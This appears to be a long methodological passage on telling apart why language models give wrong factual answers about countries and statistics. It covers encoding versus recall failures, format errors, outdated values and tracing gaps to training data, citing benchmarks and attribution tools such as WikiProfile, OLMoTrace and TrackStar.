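A model may disagree with an expert score because it knows too little about the country's institutions. The V-Dem results give this explanation some support. The gaps between model and expert scores were largest for countries where experts disagreed with each other. These countries tended to be poorer and less democratic, and Weidmann and colleagues connect this with models' weaker knowledge of non-Western regions. The models also did worse on recently changed scores, which suggests that they rely more on a country's reputation than on current facts.

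A model may also know the relevant facts but judge them differently. The experts disagreed most about the same countries, and an expert could easily score a country a point away from the average without being ignorant. The models' consistent leanings may resemble an expert's strictness or leniency. V-Dem corrects its experts' scores for this, but Weidmann and colleagues compared the models' uncorrected scores with the corrected values. Strictness alone cannot explain all the disagreement, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, and GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.64.

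Consistency does not prove that a model is exercising judgement either. A model with no information about a country might always give the second-highest answer. It would then overrate nearly every badly governed country, much as a lenient expert would.

Asking models for comparisons instead of scores can remove the effect of strictness. In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, models saw the names of two European parties and chose the more right-wing one. The scale built from GPT-6 Luna's choices had an average correlation of 0.84 with expert placements. In a similar test, models could choose which of two countries enforces its AI laws better, but the result would still not show whether a wrong choice came from missing facts.

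To find out, an evaluator could take the facts and the weights separately:

1. Ask for the facts behind the score, such as whether a law exists, which agency enforces it and how many penalties the agency has imposed.
2. Ask for a score on each component and for an overall score.
3. State the index's weights and ask for the overall score again.
4. Supply a file of verified facts and repeat the second and third steps.

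Suppose a model ranks country B above country A. It scores A at 78 for laws and 42 for enforcement, and B at 52 and 63. These scores are close to the experts', and weighting them equally gives A 60 and B 57.5. If the model ranks A first once the evaluator specifies equal weights, its original ranking differed from the experts' because it weighted laws and enforcement differently. But if it first scored A's laws at 50, then raised the score to 80 after reading about a recent act in the file, missing information was the likelier cause.

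If the gap remains after the evaluator supplies the facts and weights, they can compare the model with individual experts, whose ratings V-Dem publishes separately. The evaluator would measure how far each expert's ratings are from the average of the others, then do the same for the model. If the model is no further away than a typical expert, it is within the normal range of professional disagreement.

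A defensible judgement should also apply the same standard everywhere. Over many countries, an evaluator could look for the weight w that best reproduces the model's overall scores from its own component scores:

overall = (1 − w) × laws + w × enforcement

If one value of w fits both rich and poor countries, the model is applying a consistent standard, even if the index uses a different one. If the model systematically gives rich countries higher overall scores than their components justify, it is probably scoring them by reputation.

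If a model corrects its score after reading about A's recent act, it may still have learned of the act in training and failed to retrieve it.

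## Telling missing facts from facts the model cannot retrieve

When a model gives a wrong answer, an evaluator can change the question and check whether the answer improves. Some changes help only if the model has stored the fact, so they can separate encoding failures from recall failures. These tests are behavioural, meaning they need only the questions and the model's replies.

### Ten questions about each fact

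Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions are of three kinds:

- Two test encoding. The model receives the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. It then completes the sentence or answers a question about the bassist's name.
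- Four test knowledge without that text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band he helped to form. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in a more conversational style.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and checked them with Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous. They then examined 237 facts for which four leading models had answered at least one question incorrectly, and removed 43 as flawed.

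Thirteen models answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. Thinking here means that the model writes intermediate text before its answer. The grade for a question is

g = c / (c + i)

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect replies. A model has encoded a fact if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact only if g is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. The encoding test excludes thinking, because a model might otherwise work out a fact that it had not stored.

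These two rules give five profiles. The table shows what share of the facts fell under each for three of the models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
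| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

### Mostly failures of recall

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It also made their eight answers more consistent, which would be hard to explain if thinking only made their guesses more varied. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps these models retrieve stored facts.

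*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models recall simple facts they almost never produce without it. But when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. A wrong answer after reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Gemini 3 Pro missed rare facts mainly because it failed to recall facts it had encoded. It encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all facts it recalled, about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

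Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so it is unlikely to fix many recall failures. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that models can recognise answers they fail to produce.

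The two rules exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counts as encoded after one correct answer but as known only after four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the article's text. If the results are independent, it passes at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. In practice, a model tends to pass or fail questions about the same fact together, so the effect is smaller. Still, GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts under the full rule and only 17% when just the direct questions count. Even then, its recall failures outnumber its encoding failures by more than three to one.

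Calderon and colleagues also argue that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, but in the Gemma 3 family the larger models were better at recall too. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts for the smallest model to 23% for the largest. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32% of all facts because the smallest model had encoded very little that it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 91% to 41%.

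### Whether this applies to national statistics

Results on WikiProfile probably overstate how much models have learned about national statistics. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, looked for facts that even small models might have encoded, and excluded facts that change over time. The benchmark does include some numbers, such as the area of Kasur District in Pakistan. But the number of patents filed in Kenya in 2016 may appear only in a few tables, next to similar numbers for other countries and years, so a model could encode 98% of WikiProfile without having learned that number.

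Reverse questions also don't work well for indicators. Users ask for a country's power capacity, but few ask which country has a capacity of 3,300 MW, and several countries might fit. The results for direct questions are therefore the better guide.

The Nigerian results in *NaijaFacts* suggest that encoding may be a larger problem for statistics. The eight models averaged 59.8% on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR means, but only 8.6% on questions from the country's 2024 health survey. Afolabi and colleagues point out that the survey's figures are public but are in tables in a PDF report, whereas training data is mostly prose. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

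Their conclusion that the models lack the facts goes too far, because the models received no text to prompt their recall, even when asked to answer in English. In WikiProfile, models often failed on plain English questions about facts that they could supply when given the article.

Afolabi and colleagues also argue that recent publication is not the cause, because accuracy was just 9.2% on the 2006 census, but that figure comes from only three questions. Most of the Nigerian answers come from the health survey's final report, which dates from 2025. Two of the eight models are versions of Llama 3 8B, which is older than the report, so the original model cannot have learned from it. For at least these two models, the training cutoff is enough to explain many of the errors.

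An evaluator could adapt WikiProfile's encoding test to indicators by giving the model a table that stops just before the value. However, the model may be able to infer the value from the earlier rows. After 2,000, 2,050 and 2,100 MW, it can write 2,150 without having learned anything about the country. Sudden changes are more informative. If the table shows 1,000 MW for two years and the model writes 2,200 MW for the year in which a new dam opened, it has probably stored that value. As a control, the evaluator can put another country's name above the same numbers and check that the model no longer writes 2,200.

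Failing this test would make a knowledge gap more likely but would not prove one, because the model may have learned the value from a different text. No public test of this kind seems to exist for national statistics, so it is unclear how many wrong indicator values are recall failures.

### Supplying the start of the answer

WikiProfile requires a text like the one from which the model learned the fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much shorter cue, the first token of the correct answer. They placed it at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

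On three English benchmarks, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the improvement depended on the right token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues added together.

However, the correct token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore ran a control with four of the models, using only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and swapped the cues, so that each question had one correct and one incorrect start. The model had assigned the two starts about equal probability. If the cue only supplied information,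 the model should have continued both with equal confidence. It continued the correct start more confidently for 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the models had stored some of the answers, but probably not most of them. Suppose a model always prefers the correct start when it has stored the answer and otherwise has an even chance of doing so. If it prefers the correct start 60–67% of the time, it has stored about 20–33% of the answers. The share may be higher among other errors, because the control covers only the cases where the model was furthest from the correct start.

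Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning. The model found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They treat one success as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, a criterion they attribute to Calderon and colleagues, but one right answer in 16 attempts can be a lucky guess. WikiProfile's rule is much stricter because it excludes reasoning and requires most replies to be correct.

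First-token cueing works better for names than for numbers. If the reference value is 9%, as for access to electricity in South Sudan, the first token may be the entire number. For 2,200 MW, it reveals at least the first digit, which makes guessing much easier. Cueing also can't fix retrieval failures, only test for them, because the evaluator must already have the answer. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B search for the right first character by itself, accuracy improved only slightly. The model usually continued its own wrong first character with more confidence than the correct one.

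### Correct answers in the wrong format

A model can also retrieve a fact and still be marked wrong. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training it further on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, then fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, as if it had lost about a third of what it knew, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hardly changed.

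The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 232 cases (77.3%), the new reply was too long or in the wrong format, and the scoring accepted only an exact match. The medical training examples had paired each answer with an explanation, which probably taught the model to write more than the quiz required. Adding four sample questions and answers to the prompt corrected 270 of the 300 replies (90.0%), so at least 38 of the corrected replies must have had neither problem.

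The 77.3% figure applies to new errors after one kind of fine-tuning under very strict scoring, not to factual errors in general. But the same problem could affect comparisons between a specialised energy model and the model it came from. It could also affect numerical audits, since a program that reads only the first number in "2.2 GW" will mark it wrong against a reference value of 2,200 MW.

### Short and long answers

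A model may state a fact correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer reply. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions about 600 Wikipedia topics. The models answered each question separately and then as part of a request for five facts about the same topic. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong on 73–78% of the facts, and more often both wrong. When the results differed, the short answer was usually correct.

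Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat two wrong answers as a knowledge gap and one right answer as a retrieval failure. A right short answer is reasonable evidence that the model has stored the fact, but two wrong answers are much weaker evidence of a gap, because models in WikiProfile failed on many plain questions about facts they had encoded.

In the long replies, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Supplying several facts may make each one harder to retrieve. The later facts may also have been more obscure, if the language model that wrote the questions began with the most prominent ones. Comparing these results with accuracy when each fact is requested separately would show how much position itself matters.

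Accuracy was also 57% after four correct answers in a row but only 24% after three errors. The researchers take this as a sign that correct answers lead to more correct answers and that errors lead to more errors. Differences in difficulty between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly one of the easier ones, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being right. After three errors, that chance is about 24%.

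An evaluator who asks for a whole national profile in one reply will probably get less accurate figures than one who asks for each indicator separately. Asking again, one at a time, for the values the model got wrong is an easy first test for recall failures.

### Supplying the source text

An evaluator can also give the model a document that contains the answer. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports such a test for documents whose provisions change over time. Models answered 33.9% of the items correctly from memory and another 37.0% once they had the right document. They got the remaining 29.2% wrong even with the document.

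A model that answers correctly after reading the document may or may not have already stored the fact, because the document fixes both encoding failures and recall failures. WikiProfile's encoding test can separate the two because its text stops before the answer. Success with the full document does make several other explanations less likely, since the model evidently understood the question, could do any necessary calculation and could give the answer in an acceptable form.

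If the model still fails, it may have misread the document or reasoned badly, as in the ESGenius test, or it may have answered from memory instead. How often models answer from memory depends heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies in which a document contradicted what models had learned. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, models read fluent passages written to support a different answer and changed their answers about 96% of the time.

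Models were also less likely to follow a new document when they had first been given evidence for their original answer. It is therefore best to supply the complete source passage in a new conversation, without the earlier wrong reply. *MemoReason* (2026) found that memory had a similar influence. When researchers altered the answer in a text, all nine models became worse at extracting it, six of them significantly.

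An outdated document can also cause errors. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old passages often led models to give outdated answers even when the models had learned newer ones. If an evaluator supplies a 2015 report to test a 2022 figure, the model may get the figure wrong when it would have answered correctly without the report.

A model may get governance questions wrong even when it has the right document. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, tested whether AI systems could judge how faithful claims were to policy research reports. The systems chose among six categories, such as unsupported assertion and partial inaccuracy, and were right 48–54% of the time. That is well above the 17% or so expected from random choice, but far too unreliable for checking a country's compliance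 with a standard. Limits in reading and judgement may also help explain why web search barely improved scores on EPRI's power-sector questions.

### Dates, calculations and definitions

Like *norregel*, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that were once correct from those that never were. The distinction is clear for office holders but less clear for numbers. If a country's power capacity grew steadily from 1,000 to 2,000 MW over ten years, almost any answer between 900 and 2,200 MW is within 10% of some year's value. An evaluator should therefore look for exact matches.

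Naming the year in a question may not correct a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy fell sharply when questions named an older edition of a medical guideline instead of the current one. When given no documents, the models in *Time Present and Time Past* could often recall that a document existed, but they scored only about 2–12% on tasks that required the version in force on a given date. A model could have learned that a country has an AI law and still give the wrong rules for 2024. If it gives the same answer for several years in which the correct answer changed, it has probably not linked the values to their dates.

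A model can make calculation errors even when it has every figure. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists basic mistakes such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on comparisons between different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50–70% of the time, although probes could read the numbers' sizes more accurately from the models' activations. An evaluator can test for faulty calculation by supplying all the figures in the same unit and notation, then repeating the question with a calculator available.

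When a term's definition is disputed, the evaluator can state the intended one and check whether the answer changes. For example, a question about access to electricity could specify whether solar lanterns count. If the model then gives the reference value, its first answer may have been correct under another definition.

### Matching the test to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | What to change | Result that supports the diagnosis |
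|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Supply the source text up to the answer, then the full text | The model fails with the first and succeeds with the second |
| Recall failure | Supply the source text up to the answer, or allow thinking | The correct answer appears, and a control shows that the text did not give it away |
| Wrong format | Add sample answers or specify the unit | The model gives the same fact in a form that the scoring accepts |
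| Outdated value | Name the year, or supply a current document | The first answer matches an earlier value exactly, and the new answer is current |
| Faulty calculation | Supply every figure, then add a calculator | The answer is wrong with the figures alone and right with the calculator |
| Disputed definition | State the definition | The answer moves to the value under that definition |

In an invented example, the reference value for the Varn hydropower station's installed capacity in 2022 is 620 MW, and the model answers 480 MW.

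The evaluator starts with the easiest checks. The reply contains one number with the right unit, so format is not the problem. The evaluator then explains that installed capacity means the combined maximum output of all the turbines, and the model still answers 480 MW. When given the sizes of the five turbines, four of 120 MW and one of 140 MW, the model correctly adds them up to 620 MW. Neither a misunderstanding of the term nor an inability to add the figures seems to explain the error.

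The operator's records show that the station's capacity was exactly 480 MW until the fifth turbine opened in 2019, so the model's answer is probably outdated. Since the question named the year, the model either never learned the new value or failed to retrieve it.

To find out, the evaluator opens a new conversation and gives the model an encyclopedia article about the station that stops just before the current capacity and omits the turbine sizes. The model writes 620 MW in seven of eight attempts. When the evaluator replaces the station's name with another, the model no longer writes 620, so it did not infer the figure from the rest of the article. The model has encoded the new value, and the outdated answer is a recall failure. Letting the model think might be enough to correct the answer.

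If the model had failed to complete the article but answered 620 MW when given the full text, an encoding failure would be the most likely explanation. The evaluator could then repeat the completion test with another text, such as the operator's annual report, in case the model had learned the figure there. If the model had still answered 480 MW when given the full article, the evaluator would need to check whether the model had misread the text or relied on the older value from memory.

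## Tracing a gap to the training data

A model may fail to encode a figure, such as a power station's capacity, because no training document gave it, because too few did for the model to learn it, or because the documents that gave it contradicted each other.

The best evidence that the figure was missing from the training text would be a search that finds no document containing it, and an experiment in which the model learns the figure after developers add documents that do. Researchers can rarely provide both, because most developers keep their training data secret and training a large model twice is expensive. Most evidence therefore concerns how often a subject appears in the text, which is easier to measure than whether a particular fact appears.

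### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied models whose training data were public. They used software to identify the people, places and things in each document, then counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. As the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to more than 55%.

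A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer, and another 27% contained something relevant. They also dropped every question without a matching document because they assumed the software had missed some matches. Their results therefore provide little evidence about facts that are absent from the training text.

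People who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so questions about rare facts were not harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained another after deleting all matching documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did badly on questions with few.

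This is good evidence that the documents caused the accuracy. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of the drop may come from weaker training overall. Comparing this drop with the drop on questions whose documents stayed in C4 would have shown how large that part was.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced a set of 14,000 questions and a measure of rarity that is easier to compute, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. Questions about countries were an exception, and models often answered them correctly even for obscure subjects. A person's name can suggest their nationality, for example, so a correct answer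 about a rare subject may be a guess.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from their results that models might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. This now looks far too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly 95% of the rarest facts in WikiProfile, and it missed rare facts mainly because it failed to recall them. Rarity in the training text can therefore cause recall failures as well as gaps, and a correlation between rarity and error does not show which occurred. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still describes failures on rare, specialised and time-dependent facts as poorly characterised.

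### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some errors follow from the statistics of the training text. In their example, if a person's birthday never appears in the text, a model can't predict it from patterns in other people's birthdays.

A classic method estimates how common missing facts are from the number of facts that appear only once in a text. If 20% of the statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements of the same kind would concern people whose birthday is not in the text. A model that gives a birthday for one of these people will almost always be wrong.

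The argument makes several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in the training text.

Let s be the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N the number of statements and E the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

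error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid all errors, but its δ would be large. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small.

Take 100 million statements of birthdays, with s at 20%, E at 364 and δ at zero. The model must be wrong at least

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%

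of the time. With one million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an AI strategy, because E is then 1 and the second term alone is 2.

The 20% is a share of statements rather than people. If the other 80 million statements described a million famous people, about 95% of the people in the text would appear only once. The error rate is also weighted by statement, so questions about famous people count for more. An audit with the same number of questions about every country could therefore find a much higher error rate than the theorem's minimum.

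The theorem is compatible with a model learning facts it sees only once. Kalai and colleagues also show that a suitable algorithm could keep its error rate close to s, which requires learning nearly all the facts that appear. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the argument, adds that there is no statistical reason for such errors on facts that appear more than once, so BLOOM's poor results on facts with around ten matching documents must have some other cause.

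National statistics don't fit the theorem's assumptions well, because a country's power capacity is related to its population and income, so a model can come close without having seen the figure. The theorem also covers only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or decline questions. A developer could train a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give no credit for "I don't know". The models in Hung's June audit refused less than 0.1% of the time, which is consistent with this argument.

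### Searching the training text

When the training data are public, an evaluator can look for the fact directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of the three models it supports, the data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes a model's answer and works as follows:

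1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages with the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

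The search averages about 4.5 seconds because an index stores every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. In one example, an OLMo model generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found web pages with the same words.

To investigate a gap, an evaluator has to search the training data for both the correct answer and the model's answer. Suppose an OLMo model gives 49% as the share of people in South Sudan with access to electricity, when the reference figure is 9%. OLMoTrace would look for text that matches the wrong answer. This could find a page that gives 49% for another country or year, but it could not show whether the 9% figure was also in the data. To find out, the evaluator would have to query the index with sentences containing the correct figure.

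Finding no exact match in the training data is weak evidence of a gap, because the same fact can be written in many ways. A document may give a power station's capacity as 2,200 MW, 2.2 GW or "2.2 million kilowatts". A table may put a country's name far from its figure. OLMoTrace also excludes passages that run across a line break or a full stop, so it is poorly suited to tables and may split decimal numbers.

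*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. When researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the original source first, because each new name interrupted the match. Rewording a sentence would interrupt a match in the same way. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on extracts of 7 tokens but much worse on extracts of more than 15.

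Finding a match does not show that the model learned the fact from that document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents OLMoTrace as a way to identify memorised content and attribute it to its source, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. The model may have learned the fact from a reworded version that the search missed, or put together a common phrase without having memorised any one document.

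### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence methods address the causal question more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if a document were added to its training data or removed from it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and applied a method called TrackStar to all 365 million passages:

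1. For each passage, a program computes the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how a small training step on that passage would change each parameter.
2. It rescales the numbers, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate, and compresses the list to about 65,000 numbers.
3. It reduces the weight of patterns that all the test questions share, such as their wording, and scales every list to the same length.
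4. It does the same for the question together with its answer.
5. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

A high total means training on the passage should make the answer more probable. For about 5,400 facts, Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages with those from BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. BM25 found a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar for 51.5%. But one more training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points when the passage came from TrackStar and 0.83 when it came from BM25.

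The documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. In one example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked as most influential was about a professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

However, the extra training step favours TrackStar, because its gradients predict how such a step would affect the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training, an extra step on a document stating that fact may change little, even if the model first learned the fact from that document. To find out which documents the model learned the fact from, researchers would have to retrain the model without them, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

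Chang and colleagues also applied the method to 1,592 wrong answers and found supporting passages for 28.5%. Many of these answers were defensible. The model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed comedian, and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the key listed Australia. Most of the other passages matched the question only partly, for instance by mentioning one of the names, which suggests that the model was guessing from related information. If the same method linked the 49% for South Sudan mainly to passages about neighbouring countries, guessing would be the most likely explanation there too.

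Influence methods need testing at full scale. *TRAK* (2023) introduced an earlier method and tested it on tracing facts to their sources. When Chang and colleagues used the method to search about 300 sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct source always ranks first. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

Storage is another obstacle. TrackStar's index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes. OLMo's training data are about 29 times larger, so the same kind of index would need roughly 2,500 terabytes.

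### Clues when the data are secret

For most widely used models, outsiders cannot use either kind of tool. An evaluator can instead count documents in an open collection and assume that the model's undisclosed training data is similar. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this assumption. They ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. But the quiz covered general knowledge. A developer may have bought specialised energy data, or filtered out the tables that contain most national statistics, and an evaluator could not detect either from the open collections.

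Researchers also compare a model's errors across countries with characteristics of those countries. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, four models estimated what people in 125 countries believed about their compatriots' willingness to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Differences in internet access accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in errors, depending on the model, and differences in income accounted for a similar share. The paper attributes the pattern to the models' training data, which represents rich and well-connected countries better.

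This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Internet access and income tend to rise together, and the regressions did not control for other differences between countries. A model that gives similar answers for every country will also make larger errors where opinion is unusual.

The reference data could also be less accurate for poorer countries. The survey had about 1,000 respondents in a typical country. If their individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average would be about 1.5 points, too small to explain errors of 5 to 15 points. But a survey that failed to reach remote villages could have a larger error, and a larger sample would not correct it.

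The most detailed prompts gave each country's income and the actual share of people willing to contribute. Swapping the country names in these prompts barely changed the errors, so the models were mostly working from the supplied figures and may not have been recalling anything. Large errors for a country therefore don't necessarily mean that the training text had little about it.

More direct evidence about what training data contains also has limits. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) cites an audit in which material from South America made up less than 0.2% of datasets on average, and describes such small shares as a likely cause of regional knowledge gaps. However, the audit included speech and video datasets as well as text. It also measured where material came from, and a dataset compiled in the United States can contain a great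 deal about Brazil.

### Training cutoffs

A training cutoff is one of the few facts developers often publish about secret training data. An evaluator can use it to rule out that a model learned a figure only if they know when the figure was published, which may be long after the year it describes. The climate survey took place in 2021 and 2022, but its results were not published until February 2024, after GPT-4o mini's reported cutoff of October 2023. The model could have learned a lot about the survey years, but not the survey's results.

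Even so, its average error was only 9.0 points when the prompt gave only the country's name. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a cutoff in July 2024, had an average error of 7.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a cutoff in January 2025, had an average error of 13.0 points. The model with the latest cutoff did worst, so access to the published results cannot be the main reason for the differences. Neither a fairly accurate estimate nor a poor one shows whether the figure was in the training text.

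Figures published shortly before a cutoff are an intermediate case. Suppose a country's power capacity for 2021 came out in early 2022, and 500 web pages had repeated it by the cutoff in January 2024. The figure for 2022 came out in November 2023, and only four pages had repeated it by then. Both figures predate the cutoff, but the model is much less likely to answer correctly about the second because so few pages contain it.

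Across many countries, accuracy might be 40% for each year up to 2021, 25% for 2022 and 5% for 2023. A gap in the training data could explain the drop, but the recent values might also be harder to guess, for example because countries have started building solar farms faster. A later version of the model can help separate these explanations. If its cutoff and its drop in accuracy both come a year later, the training data are the more likely cause.

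### Adding energy texts

Developers can test for a gap by adding the text they believe is missing. *Towards EnergyGPT* describes an experiment of this kind, although it was not designed to test for particular gaps. EnergyGPT is a version of Llama 3.1-8B further trained on text about energy. About 83% of the training mix came from some 40,000 scientific papers on energy. Another 16% came from energy-related documents in the Pile, a public collection of text, and the rest was general text to keep the model from losing other abilities.

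The developers trained two versions. In one, they adjusted all 8 billion parameters. In the other, they left these unchanged and trained about 10.5 million additional parameters, a technique called LoRA. The results were:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | EnergyGPT, all parameters | EnergyGPT, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (233 questions) | 73% | 86% | 89% |
| True or false (100 statements) | 95% | 94% | 94% |
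| Open questions: factual and technical quality (0–10) | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Open questions: clarity and style (0–10) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 |

These results do not show that the original model lacked facts about energy. The LoRA version improved most on multiple choice, but its gain in factual quality on open questions was not statistically significant. If it had learned many new facts, it should have improved on both. The developers also noticed that EnergyGPT had become good at giving only the letter of an answer, so some of the multiple-choice gain may come from following the format.

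The version with all parameters adjusted probably improved in substance, since its score for factual and technical quality rose by almost a point. But this score averages relevance, correctness and two ratings of technical depth, so it could rise because answers became more technical, without any new facts. Clarity and style improved twice as much. After training, EnergyGPT still invented figures and confused the contents of China's 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans. Engineering papers may rarely cover such matters, so these errors do not show that adding text fails.

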